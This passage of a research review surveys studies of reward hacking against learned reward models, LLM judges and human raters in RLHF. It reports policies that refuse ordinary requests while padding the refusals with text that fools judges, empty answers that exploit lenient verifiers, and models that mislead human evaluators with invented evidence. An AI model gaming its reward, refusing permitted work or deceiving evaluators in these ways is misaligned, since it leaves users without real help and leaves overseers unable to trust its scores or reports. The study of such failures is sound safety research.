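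Two policy sizes are weak evidence for that conclusion. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a closer study might find trends they missed, and leogao calls the result "very preliminary evidence". *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), a study of repeated retraining, nevertheless cites it to help justify using a policy of only 410 million parameters. That choice saves computation, but the study therefore can't show whether larger policies behave differently. At least one later experiment suggests that they do. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the largest policy peaked earliest in training against a reward model that reasons before it gives a verdict.

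A larger policy can also appear to overoptimize less. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. Policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters summarized Reddit posts, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for the gold score. Quality again rose and then fell, and the reinforcement-learning formula fitted it well, although a quadratic in *d* did about as well. The smallest policy deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to it. But in these methods the policy is, in effect, also its own reward model, so the result can't separate the effect of a larger policy from that of a larger reward model.

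### Sudden jumps as agents become more capable

Evidence from outside language modeling suggests that a more capable policy can behave much worse when trained on the same flawed reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine faulty, hand-written proxy rewards in four simulated environments. They varied the agents' capability by changing model size, how finely the agents could control their actions, observation noise and training time. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward. They reported five cases of misalignment and four phase transitions, in which a modest increase in capability sharply changed behavior and reduced true reward.

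One environment simulated cars merging onto a highway. The proxy rewarded high average speed, but the real aim was short journeys. Less capable agents merged normally, while more capable ones learned to hold cars on the ramp, which kept the highway moving quickly but left those cars stuck.

This doesn't directly contradict the policy-size result. A hand-written reward can contain one large loophole that an agent may find only above a certain level of skill. A learned reward model probably has many smaller errors, and a fine-tuned language model of either size can already produce many of the answers that exploit them. That would explain why Gao and colleagues found smooth curves and Pan and colleagues found jumps, though neither study tests this explanation. Pan and colleagues also counted longer training as greater capability, while Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal KL. Some of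 the apparent effect of capability in Pan and colleagues' study could therefore come from more optimization.

The jumps give developers reason to distrust extrapolation, because a curve fitted to weak policies could look reassuring until a stronger policy finds a loophole.

### What limited preference data can support

A reward model's ability depends on its training data as well as its size. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization. The comparisons had to be new, since training four times on the same 2,000 brought no improvement, while training once on 8,000 helped considerably. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Larger models didn't pass this threshold much earlier than smaller ones, but Gao and colleagues caution in a footnote that this finding contradicts some of OpenAI's other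 internal results and may be peculiar to the setup.

The 2022 experiments produced no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one:

attainable gain in gold score ∝ √min(log *M*, *K*).

*M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and *K* is the KL budget, the furthest the developer lets the policy move. The smaller of log *M* and *K* sets the limit.

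Aouad and colleagues start with a simplified model in which there is a large pool of possible answers, and a fraction *p* of them is relevant to each prompt. Each answer's gold reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of *n* draws beats the average by about σ√(2 log *n*), and selecting it uses roughly log *n* nats when *n* is large. A budget of *K* nats should therefore yield a gain of about σ√(2*K*), and they prove that no policy can exceed this. Since *d* is √*K*, the gain grows linearly with *d*, which also accounts for the early, rising part of the 2022 curves.

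The limit from data comes from counting. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, and they give no information about any others, whose expected reward is just the average. At best, the policy can find the best answer among those that the data cover and the prompt makes relevant, of which there are about 2*pM*. Together, the two limits give

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}).

Once *K* exceeds the logarithmic term, a larger budget can't raise this ceiling, because the developer has no evidence to distinguish the remaining answers. If every answer were relevant to every prompt (*p* = 1), 600 comparisons would support a budget of about 7.1 nats, and 300,000 would support about 13.3. With 500 times as much data, the ceiling on the gain would rise by only 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

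This ceiling levels off, whereas the 2022 curves turn downward. It describes the best possible use of the data. A proxy that gave every unfamiliar answer an average score would do no damage, however hard one optimized against it. But actual reward models give some unfamiliar answers high scores, and optimization selects those answers. The law therefore indicates when further optimization stops helping, but not how much harm it does afterwards.

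To test the predicted effect of data, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A fixed 4-billion-parameter policy generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-*n* selection could reach with each proxy. They also tried "tilting", which reweights the answers in favor of high proxy scores and approximates what ideal reinforcement learning under a KL penalty would produce.

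The predicted √log *M* curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold score in all ten combinations of proxy size, selection method and label noise. For the smallest proxy with clean labels and best-of-*n*, it explained 99.2%, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √*M* and 57.1% for a straight line in *M*. But plain log *M* explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better than √log *M*. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, √log *M* fitted better than log *M* by a clearer and statistically significant margin. The data therefore strongly support diminishing returns, but support the exact formula more modestly.

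The experiment also differs from the setting the theory describes. Every test prompt was new, so none of the answers that the proxies scored had appeared in the comparisons. Taken literally, the theory would predict no gain from those comparisons. The fraction *p* represents how well a reward model generalizes from one prompt to another, and the experiment doesn't measure it separately. The fit also left the height and slope of the curve free, so it tested how the peak grows with *M* but not exactly where extra KL stops helping.

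The formula doesn't explicitly include the policy's ability or the capability gap. A stronger policy could still change σ, the spread of quality among its answers, or produce answers less like the reward model's training data. Aouad and colleagues drew every answer from the same policy and never trained it against a proxy, so their results don't show whether a stronger policy would find errors in the proxy that selection from a fixed set of answers misses.

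## What do policies learn when a language model hands out the reward?

Some newer judges, unlike the reward models that Gao and colleagues tested, reason in writing before they score an answer. They usually do better on tests of judging, but that doesn't make them safe to train against. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies with judges that reason and judges that don't, and found that the policy with the best scores had stopped giving useful answers.

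### Small judges that imitate a large one

Liu and colleagues kept the basic design from 2022, in which a large model's judgments are treated as the truth. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers to a wide range of user requests on a scale from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges on about 164,000 of these scored answers, using Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

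Non-reasoning judges learned to predict the gold judge's score directly. Reasoning judges, which Liu and colleagues limited to 8 billion parameters because of the cost, learned in two stages. They first imitated the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, a method called distillation. Reinforcement learning then gave them a reward of

1 − (*ŝ* − *s*)²/81,

where *ŝ* is the judge's score and *s* is the gold score. A judge that was three points off received 0.89, and one that was nine points off received nothing. This stage mainly fixed formatting. It cut the share of malformed verdicts from 5–10% to less than 1%.

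Three policies, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, then trained against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. Training used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes several answers to each prompt, here eight, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. During training, the gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts but never supplied the reward.

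With non-reasoning judges, the results resembled the 2022 curves. Most policies reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them. Their gold scores rose and then fell, and every policy ended in severe reward hacking. A larger judge allowed a higher peak and delayed the decline, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it. Liu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty at four strengths with that judge, and none of them prevented the decline.

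### High gold scores for bad answers

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. From the curves alone, reasoning judges would have appeared to solve the problem.

Liu and colleagues also checked by hand about 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The policy consistently refused ordinary requests and surrounded its refusals with text that led judges to approve them. The instructions for the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, already told it to give manipulative answers a very low score. Liu and colleagues rewrote those instructions several times, eventually targeting this specific pattern, but the judge still missed it.

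The training judge had learned by imitating gpt-oss-120b, so it is not very surprising that the two had the same weakness. But the same outputs also fooled GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model that was not used in the training. GPT-4.1 was the judge for Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark with 250 creative-writing requests and 500 difficult ones, many about software or mathematics. The benchmark compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, so a score of 50% means the model did as well as the baseline.

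Liu and colleagues also trained a Llama policy with a pairwise judge, which picks the better of two answers. Each answer's reward was the share of the other seven answers in its group that it beat. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size, and training took roughly six times as long, so they tried this only with the Llama policy and 8-billion-parameter judges. A non-reasoning pairwise judge again led to severe hacking. The table gives benchmark results for both Llama policies trained with reasoning judges and for some ordinary models.

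| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with a scoring reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 78.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B (Nvidia) | 36.4% | 8.2% |

The benchmark adjusts these scores for style, such as length and formatting. Without that adjustment, the policy trained with the pairwise judge scored 99.2% and 97.2%, higher than every ordinary model on the list. GPT-4.1 tended to confuse this policy's text with the user's request.

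An 8-billion-parameter policy had therefore fooled two far more capable models without training against either, so exploitability doesn't depend only on the capability gap. A judge can be much more capable than the policy in general and still miss the one kind of output that the policy has spent a thousand steps refining.

However, this result comes from only one base model. The two Qwen policies didn't reach the same level, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the base models. Both fooled judges date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

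The result also makes gold scores harder to trust. In the 2022 experiments, a falling gold score revealed the hacking, but here the gold score rose while the answers became useless. A study that uses a stronger model as its gold standard needs someone to read a sample of the outputs, particularly after a sudden improvement.

### Why agreement with the gold judge was a poor guide

Liu and colleagues measured how closely each small judge agreed with the gold judge on answers from outside the training data. On their scale, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. They also varied how the judges learned and how long the judges reasoned.

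| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Outcome on gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Severe hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Similar hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | Similar hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Similar hacking |
| 8B, distilled, about 43 tokens of reasoning | 79.9 | More hacking than with 200 tokens |
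| 8B, distilled, about 200 tokens | 86.0 | Better, but below the longest reasoning |
| 8B, distilled, about 980 tokens | 89.3 | High scores |
| 4B, distilled, long reasoning | 85.9 | High scores |

The gold judge wrote the rubrics, which listed what a good answer to each request should contain. With them, the 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge slightly more often than the best reasoning judge did, but policies still hacked it. Distillation raised the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's agreement by less than a point but reversed the outcome of training. Such small differences in agreement on ordinary answers are weak evidence of how a judge will treat the unusual answers that training produces.

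A judge also needed some minimum ability. Gold scores still declined with the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, though less than with its non-reasoning counterpart. An off-the-shelf Qwen3 4B model that reasoned but had no training on the gold judge's scores produced only limited improvement.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a reasoning judge needs access to the gold judge's reasoning and has to reason at length. Their evidence also fits the possibility that distillation copies the gold judge's errors along with its standards. A policy trained against a close copy would then find exploits that also work on the original, which would raise its gold score. A judge trained without distillation would have more errors of its own, and exploiting those wouldn't raise the gold score. If so, some of the apparent benefit of distillation is just better transfer of exploits. This can't fully explain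 the results, because the outputs also fooled GPT-4.1, which wasn't the source of the copied reasoning. It is also unclear how much of the Qwen policies' smaller gains came from better answers, since the detailed examples all come from Llama policies.

### Predicting which exploit comes first

A judge can reward an exploit only if the policy produces it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* turns this into a prediction that a developer can make before training. For each kind of bad answer, the study defines

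exposure = *N* × *p* × *f*,

where *N* is the number of answers the policy writes per training step, *p* is the share of them that are of that kind (the policy's propensity), and *f* is the share of that kind that the judge accepts. Exposure is therefore the number of rewarded answers of that kind to expect at each step when training begins.

In one run, 2.13% of the policy's answers simply claimed authority for being correct, and the judge accepted 61% of such answers. Another 0.59% claimed a justification without working anything out, and the judge accepted 90% of those. With 256 answers per step, the exposures were

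256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3 for claims of authority, and

256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 ≈ 1.4 for claims of a justification.

The policy exploited the claims of authority first, starting at step 60, although testing the judge alone would have suggested that the claimed justifications were the bigger danger.

The study's policy was a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, which solved mathematics problems while one of seven judges compared its answers with the correct ones. The exploits were 14 known kinds of empty answer, such as stray punctuation, a single word of approval or the opening of a solution with nothing after it. The policy produced these unprompted in only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers, and three control runs of 300 steps produced no exploitation.

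The researchers therefore planted the exploits in the policy before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned it on its own correct answers, replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of them with examples of each kind of exploit. They made three versions of the policy, so that each kind appeared once at each rate. They could then pair the same judge with a policy that often produced a given exploit and with another that rarely did, which separated the effect of the policy's propensity from the effect of the judge's leniency.

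Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first exploit had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest acceptance rate in 6 and the highest propensity in 2. In 5 of the runs, it led on neither factor alone. Exposure had a less clear advantage in predicting which kinds the policy would exploit at all. In the 24 runs used for the main test, exposure ranked an exploited kind above an unexploited one 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for acceptance rate and 84.7% for propensity alone.

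Ranking the judges by ordinary accuracy did worse than guessing, at 37.9%. One judge was a fine-tuned version of another. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on the policy's normal answers from 93.3% to 97.9%, but also made it much more likely to accept some empty answers. On difficult problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

The most convincing evidence comes from predictions recorded before training. In each of six runs, the researchers planted only two exploits, together making up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose pairs for which exposure disagreed with one of the simpler measures. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit every time, and each one appeared within the predicted range of steps. The range was wide, though. In the worked example, it ran from step 44 to step 153, with a best guess of step 82.

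In four more runs, a rule rejected one kind of exploit, as a developer might do to patch a known loophole. Exposure correctly identified the first exploit in three of the four runs, while acceptance rate alone identified it in none. Blocking the exploit that had previously appeared first delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in another, before a different exploit replaced it.

All the exploitation happened on problems that the policy found hard. This follows partly from how GRPO weights rewards. Suppose the judge accepts a share *q* of the eight answers in a group, and each accepted answer earns a reward of 1. The average reward is *q*, and the standard deviation is √(8*q*(1 − *q*)/7). GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, so each accepted answer receives a weight of

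(1 − *q*) / √(8*q*(1 − *q*)/7) = √(7(1 − *q*)/(8*q*)).

The weight is about 1.9 when the judge accepts 20% of answers and about 0.7 when it accepts 64%. Early in training, the actual acceptance rates on hard and easy problems were close to these two figures, respectively, so an accepted exploit counted for about 2.6 times as much on hard problems. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, which could account for some of the difference. But if the weighting explanation is right, a policy is most likely to learn an exploit when it is working near the limit of its ability and produces few correct answers for training to reinforce instead.

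Exposure at the start doesn't predict what happens later. In six runs, a second exploit emerged after the first, and each time the judge accepted the second more readily. Once most of the policy's answers use the first exploit, it no longer scores above the group average, and training favors any kind of answer the policy still produces that the judge accepts more often.

An audit of this kind also covers only exploits that someone has thought to list. The policies in Liu and colleagues' experiment needed no planted examples, and their gold scores jumped only after hundreds of steps. A very low starting propensity to exploit would explain the delay, and different propensities could explain why the three base models had different outcomes. Nobody has measured these propensities, and the evidence for exposure so far comes from a single small policy with planted exploits in mathematics.

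### People as judges

Developers often train a policy against a reward model built from human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This can select for answers that people misjudge. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported an early and much-cited demonstration of this.

Wen and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study. Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

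After training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but barely more of the outputs were correct. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with the other. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise.

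The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and cited more convincing invented evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read but passed the tests that evaluators wrote for them. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly more time on the programs after training, so they hadn't become careless. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on true correctness instead, it misled people far less often.

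The experiment is seriously flawed as evidence about ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll attribute much of the result to bugs in the training setup. Their longer post, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, explains that the code cut passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to 482 during training, so the policy usually couldn't have known the right answer. The reward models didn't see the passage, so they could reward only arguments that sounded right.

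Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full passages, switched to a model that could read them and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose along with the reward, but they tested only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study. When they cut the passages again but kept the new model and its reasoning, accuracy dropped but the hacking didn't return, so the missing text alone can't explain the original result.

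In a reply included in the post, Wen and colleagues say that training software commonly cuts long texts, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitated people who have no time to check it. Imitating such people is reasonable, but the original paper presented its setup as standard practice and didn't mention either choice. People still accepted many more wrong answers from these models after training, but the paper didn't measure how often RLHF has this effect when the policy and the reward model can see the evidence.

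People also approve wrong answers that training has not selected for persuasiveness. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied how people check an AI system they believe is usually right. In their main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4.

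Participants with the list answered 73% of the questions correctly, and those without it answered 74%. Someone who accepted every answer from GPT-4 without any research would have scored 75%. In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

In a smaller experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people question GPT-3.5 in conversation before settling on an answer. They were right 71% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone, which again scored 75%. Participants who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers did better on the questions the model had got wrong, but not significantly better overall. In 72 conversations, the participant answered correctly although the model had originally chosen the wrong answer. In 40 of these, the participant succeeded by drawing out contradictions or piecing together information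 from several questions. Participants would have fewer contradictions to find if a model defended its mistakes consistently.

Recchia and colleagues caution that their results apply to simple methods of checking and are little evidence about more elaborate ones. They also reanalyzed an earlier study in which people and a model did better together than either did alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Participants probably did well by answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest. This works as long as people know things the model doesn't, but it gives them no way to catch the model's mistakes on other questions.

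## Which matters more, the judge's own ability or the gap?

Most of the training experiments described so far varied the judge and kept the policy the same. Changing the judge changes both its ability and the gap between it and the policy, so these experiments can't show which of the two matters more for exploitability.

Testing whether the judge's own ability or the gap matters more requires comparing pairs of models that have the same gap but judges of different ability. Suppose one policy scores 60 out of 100 on a test and trains against a judge that scores 50, while another policy scores 70 and trains against a judge that scores 60. Both gaps are 10 points, so if the gap determines how fast a policy hacks its judge, both policies should take equally long. If the judge's own ability determines it, the first policy should hack its judge sooner, because that judge is weaker.

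A simple formula helps to show what this comparison can establish. Let *P* be the policy's ability and *J* the judge's, and suppose that

speed of hacking = *c* + *xP* − *yJ*,

where *c*, *x* and *y* are constants. On the gap account, *x* equals *y*, because only *P* − *J* matters. On the judge account, *x* is zero. Moving from the weaker pair to the stronger one raises *P* and *J* by 10 each, so the speed changes by 10(*x* − *y*). If hacking slows down, *y* must be larger than *x*, and the pure gap account is wrong. But *x* could still be above zero, which would mean that stronger policies do hack a given judge faster. To estimate *x*, one has to train policies of different ability against the same judge. Even then, *x* includes anything else that speeds up a stronger policy, such as learning more from each training step.

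### Pairs with similar gaps

Wang ran the most direct test of the two accounts. He trained two small policies, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school arithmetic problems. Before reinforcement learning, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems. He paired four judges with both policies and four more with only one policy each, making 12 combinations, and did 42 training runs in total. Each judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. It answered yes or no without reasoning first, and the reward depended on how strongly it leaned toward yes.

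Wang set each judge's threshold so that it initially accepted 80% of the policy's right answers. If *f*₀ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts at the start and *f* the share that it accepts later, the fooled share is

(*f* − *f*₀) / (1 − *f*₀).

One judge accepted 26.5% of the smaller policy's wrong answers at first and 86% late in training, so its fooled share was about 81%. Subtracting the initial rate, *f*₀, excludes errors the judge made from the start. Wang measured the pace of hacking as the number of steps before the fooled share reached 30% or 50%, and its depth as the average fooled share over steps 101 to 150.

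For the judge's ability, he used the chance that it scored a random right answer from the policy above a random wrong one before reinforcement learning began. Statisticians call this the AUC. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect judge scores 1. For the policy's ability, he used its accuracy. The judge's lead over the policy is then

log[AUC / (1 − AUC)] − log[accuracy / (1 − accuracy)],

which is the capability gap with its sign reversed. Sorting answers and solving problems are different skills, so a lead of zero doesn't mean that the two models are equally able. One can still ask which of two judges has the larger lead.

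The table gives the results for the four judges that trained both policies.

| Judge | Steps to 30% fooled, 0.5B policy | Steps to 30% fooled, 1.5B policy | Depth, 0.5B policy | Depth, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 14 | 17 | 98% | 97% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19 | 34 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 17 | 23 | 82% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49 | 45 | 37% | 41% |

Wang chose two comparisons before training any policy against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge. One compares that judge, paired with the smaller policy, with the 7-billion-parameter judge, paired with the larger policy. The 3-billion-parameter judge had the larger lead over its policy (2.40, compared with 1.49) and was also larger relative to it (6.3 times its size, compared with 4.9). On the gap account, fooling it should have taken at least as long. But its fooled share reached 30% after 17 steps, compared with 45 for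 the 7-billion-parameter judge, and 50% after 26 steps, compared with 90. The policy also had to change less to fool it. Where Wang measured KL, the fooled share reached 30% at 5 to 7 nats with the 3-billion-parameter judge and at 14 to 16 with the larger one.

The other comparison came out the same way. The 1.5-billion-parameter judge led the smaller policy by 1.76, while the 3-billion-parameter judge led the larger one by only 0.99. The smaller judge still reached 30% first, after 14 steps compared with 23 for the larger judge. In the formula, *y* is larger than *x*.

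Comparing the two policies under the same judge gives an idea of *x*. With three of the four judges, the larger policy took longer to reach 30%, and with the fourth it was only slightly faster. That agrees with the 2022 experiments, in which policies of two sizes peaked at almost the same KL.

One result favored the gap account, but Wang rightly doesn't rely on it. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy took about 90 steps to reach a fooled share of 50%. The smaller policy's figure was 192, which is an estimate because three of its four runs ended before reaching 50%. Under a rule Wang had set in advance, this difference counted as an effect of the policy. However, the fooled share leveled off near 40% with this judge, so small fluctuations could decide whether a run ever passed 50%. The two policies took nearly the same number of steps to reach 30%, and after Wang corrected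 for right answers that his scoring program had misread as wrong, the depth was 37% for both.

A larger policy might be better at fooling a judge and still look slower at it, because it solves more problems and so has fewer wrong answers for training to reinforce. Wang's data allow a partial check, using 324 problems that both policies got wrong in every attempt before training. The larger policy had no advantage on these problems. Late in training, the fooled share with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge was 83% for the smaller policy and 66% for the larger. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, it was 37% for the smaller policy and 34% for the larger.

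Weak judges also did much more damage. Under the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the smaller policy's accuracy on held-out problems fell from 33% to 9%, while the judge came to accept nearly all of its answers. Under the 7-billion-parameter judge, the policy's accuracy stayed at 33%, and the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 47% to 58%.

### How far this settles the question

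Across all 12 combinations, judges with a higher AUC tended to be fooled less deeply (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation with the judge's lead was weaker (−0.30, interval −0.80 to 0.34). The interval for the difference between the two correlations reaches zero, and Wang concludes that 12 combinations are too few to formally separate the two explanations. For any one policy, the judge's lead is its AUC on another scale minus a constant, so both measures rank that policy's judges nearly identically. Nearly all the evidence for telling the explanations apart therefore comes from comparing the two policies.

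AUC also depends partly on the policy, because Wang measured it on each policy's own answers. All four judges in the table had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers, and for the 1.5-billion-parameter judge it fell from 0.74 to 0.68. Before any training, then, the larger policy's mistakes were somewhat harder to tell from its right answers. In a correlation with AUC, this effect counts as part of the judge's ability, although it comes from the policy.

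Wang did not test the case that matters most to safety researchers, a judge clearly weaker than its policy. The closest he came was a Qwen3 judge with 0.6 billion parameters, which solved about as many problems as the 1.5-billion-parameter policy it trained. This judge took 18 steps to reach the 30% mark, compared with 17 for the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, and 30 steps to reach the 50% mark, compared with 21. He found no sign that being smaller than the policy made it fail sooner. But the smaller judge had a slightly higher AUC and came from a different model series than the larger one. Both judges also ended up almost completely fooled, which left little room for a difference in how badly they were fooled.

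The study tested only two small policies, so it also can't rule out a threshold above which a policy becomes much better at finding errors, as happened with some of Pan and colleagues' agents. It covers one kind of problem and only judges that don't reason, with two to four runs per combination. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, ran the computations and wrote the manuscript under the direction of Wang, the only human author, who reports checking all the results himself. Nobody else appears to have repeated the experiment.

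Even if the judge's own ability matters more than the gap, parameter count is a poor measure of that ability. Within each of Wang's three model families, the policy fooled the larger judge less deeply. But among judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the depth was 37% for Qwen2.5, 67% for Llama 3.1 and 85% for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

The smallest judge in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, xVerify, has half a billion parameters, a third of the policy's size. It accepted each kind of empty answer on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy learned to exploit it. A general-purpose Qwen2.5 judge with 7 billion parameters accepted one kind of empty answer on 69% of problems and another on 86%. Policies planted with those two kinds exploited it in both runs. These judges could see the correct answer and only had to compare a response with it, a much easier job than Wang's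 judges had. But a small model that does one narrow job well can evidently withstand a larger policy, at least against the exploits tested.

That study also suggests why the policy's general ability might matter so little for how soon exploitation begins. In its main runs, exploitation began once a policy had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded answers of one kind, so a policy that produced such answers twice as often reached that point in about half the steps. How often a policy writes a particular bad answer is separate from how capable it is, and a weak policy may well write it more often than a strong one.

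### Larger judges, larger policies

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* covers a wider range of sizes, with judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and policies of 0.6 to 8 billion, all from Qwen3. The policies wrote short stories, which have no answer key, so the gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which had received more votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs.

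The smaller judges learned to reproduce the gold judge's choices in one of two ways. "Answer-only" judges were trained on the gold verdicts as examples and gave a verdict immediately. Reasoning judges were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts, and they wrote out their thinking before giving one. During policy training, the policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge picked one, and the update made the policy more likely to write similar stories. Every 10 steps, the researchers sampled new stories, and they later used the gold judge's comparisons to calculate Elo ratings for them.

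With a 4-billion-parameter policy and answer-only judges, the policy's peak rating rose from 1,488 with a judge of its own size to 1,549 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter one. Using a larger judge can therefore still help when the judge is already larger than its policy. This counts against the idea that a judge only needs to match its policy, but not against the broader view that the gap between them matters more, since the larger judge also had a larger lead. With reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one (1,507 against 1,451).

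The researchers fitted a formula to 16 training runs, using the average of each run's five best ratings. The table shows how much the policy's rating rose with each doubling in size.

| Type of judge | Doubling the policy | Doubling the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | +176 Elo | +136 Elo |
| Reasoning | +119 Elo | +116 Elo |

On the usual Elo scale, a policy with a 136-point lead wins about 69% of comparisons. The formula fits six coefficients to 16 runs, with one run per combination, so it shouldn't be extrapolated far beyond these results.

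The ratings also don't measure exploitability directly. A larger policy writes better stories to begin with, so its rating can be higher even if it exploits the judge more. The training step at which quality starts to fall is more informative. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies peaked around step 460, near the end of training. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked near step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy near step 130. After the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked, its own judge kept rating it higher while its gold rating fell by about 300 points.

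This is the best evidence so far that *x* is above zero and that a stronger policy exploits the same judge sooner. But it comes from one run per policy, and the researchers counted training steps instead of measuring KL. If a larger policy changes more per step, it could reach the same point on the same curve earlier. The early decline also depended on the kind of judge. With an answer-only judge of the same size, the 8-billion-parameter policy didn't peak until step 450, and it reached the highest rating of any combination.

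How hard the training pushed the policy also mattered, sometimes for the better. In a 260-step test with an answer-only judge, more optimization mostly helped. When the researchers made the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point 50 times weaker, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122.

### A good evaluator can be a poor source of reward

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, answer-only judges trained better policies than reasoning judges in seven of the eight settings compared, all except the one with the smallest policy. Policies trained by answer-only judges peaked 126 Elo points higher on average, even though at every size the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of human-written stories. The two types of judge were also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

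More training could also make a judge more accurate but less useful for training a policy. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of pairs after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the policy trained with the 250-step version was better.

A judge's average accuracy on a fixed set of pairs doesn't show which errors it makes or how often they will come up in training. Suppose one judge is right 80% of the time and makes its errors at random. Those errors slow the policy's learning but don't push it in any particular direction. Suppose a second judge is perfect except that it always prefers a story with a certain opening line, which has no bearing on quality. If exactly one story has that opening in 10% of the test pairs, the judge is wrong on half of those and scores 95%. But training consistently rewards the opening, so the policy uses it more often.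 When half of the policy's stories have it, exactly one story in a pair has it half the time, and the judge's accuracy falls to 75%. Once every story has it, the judge's accuracy rises to 100%, even though the policy has learned a useless habit.

In the experiment, when the policy and the answer-only judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the policy's best-rated point began with the same line. The gold judge still rated them highly.

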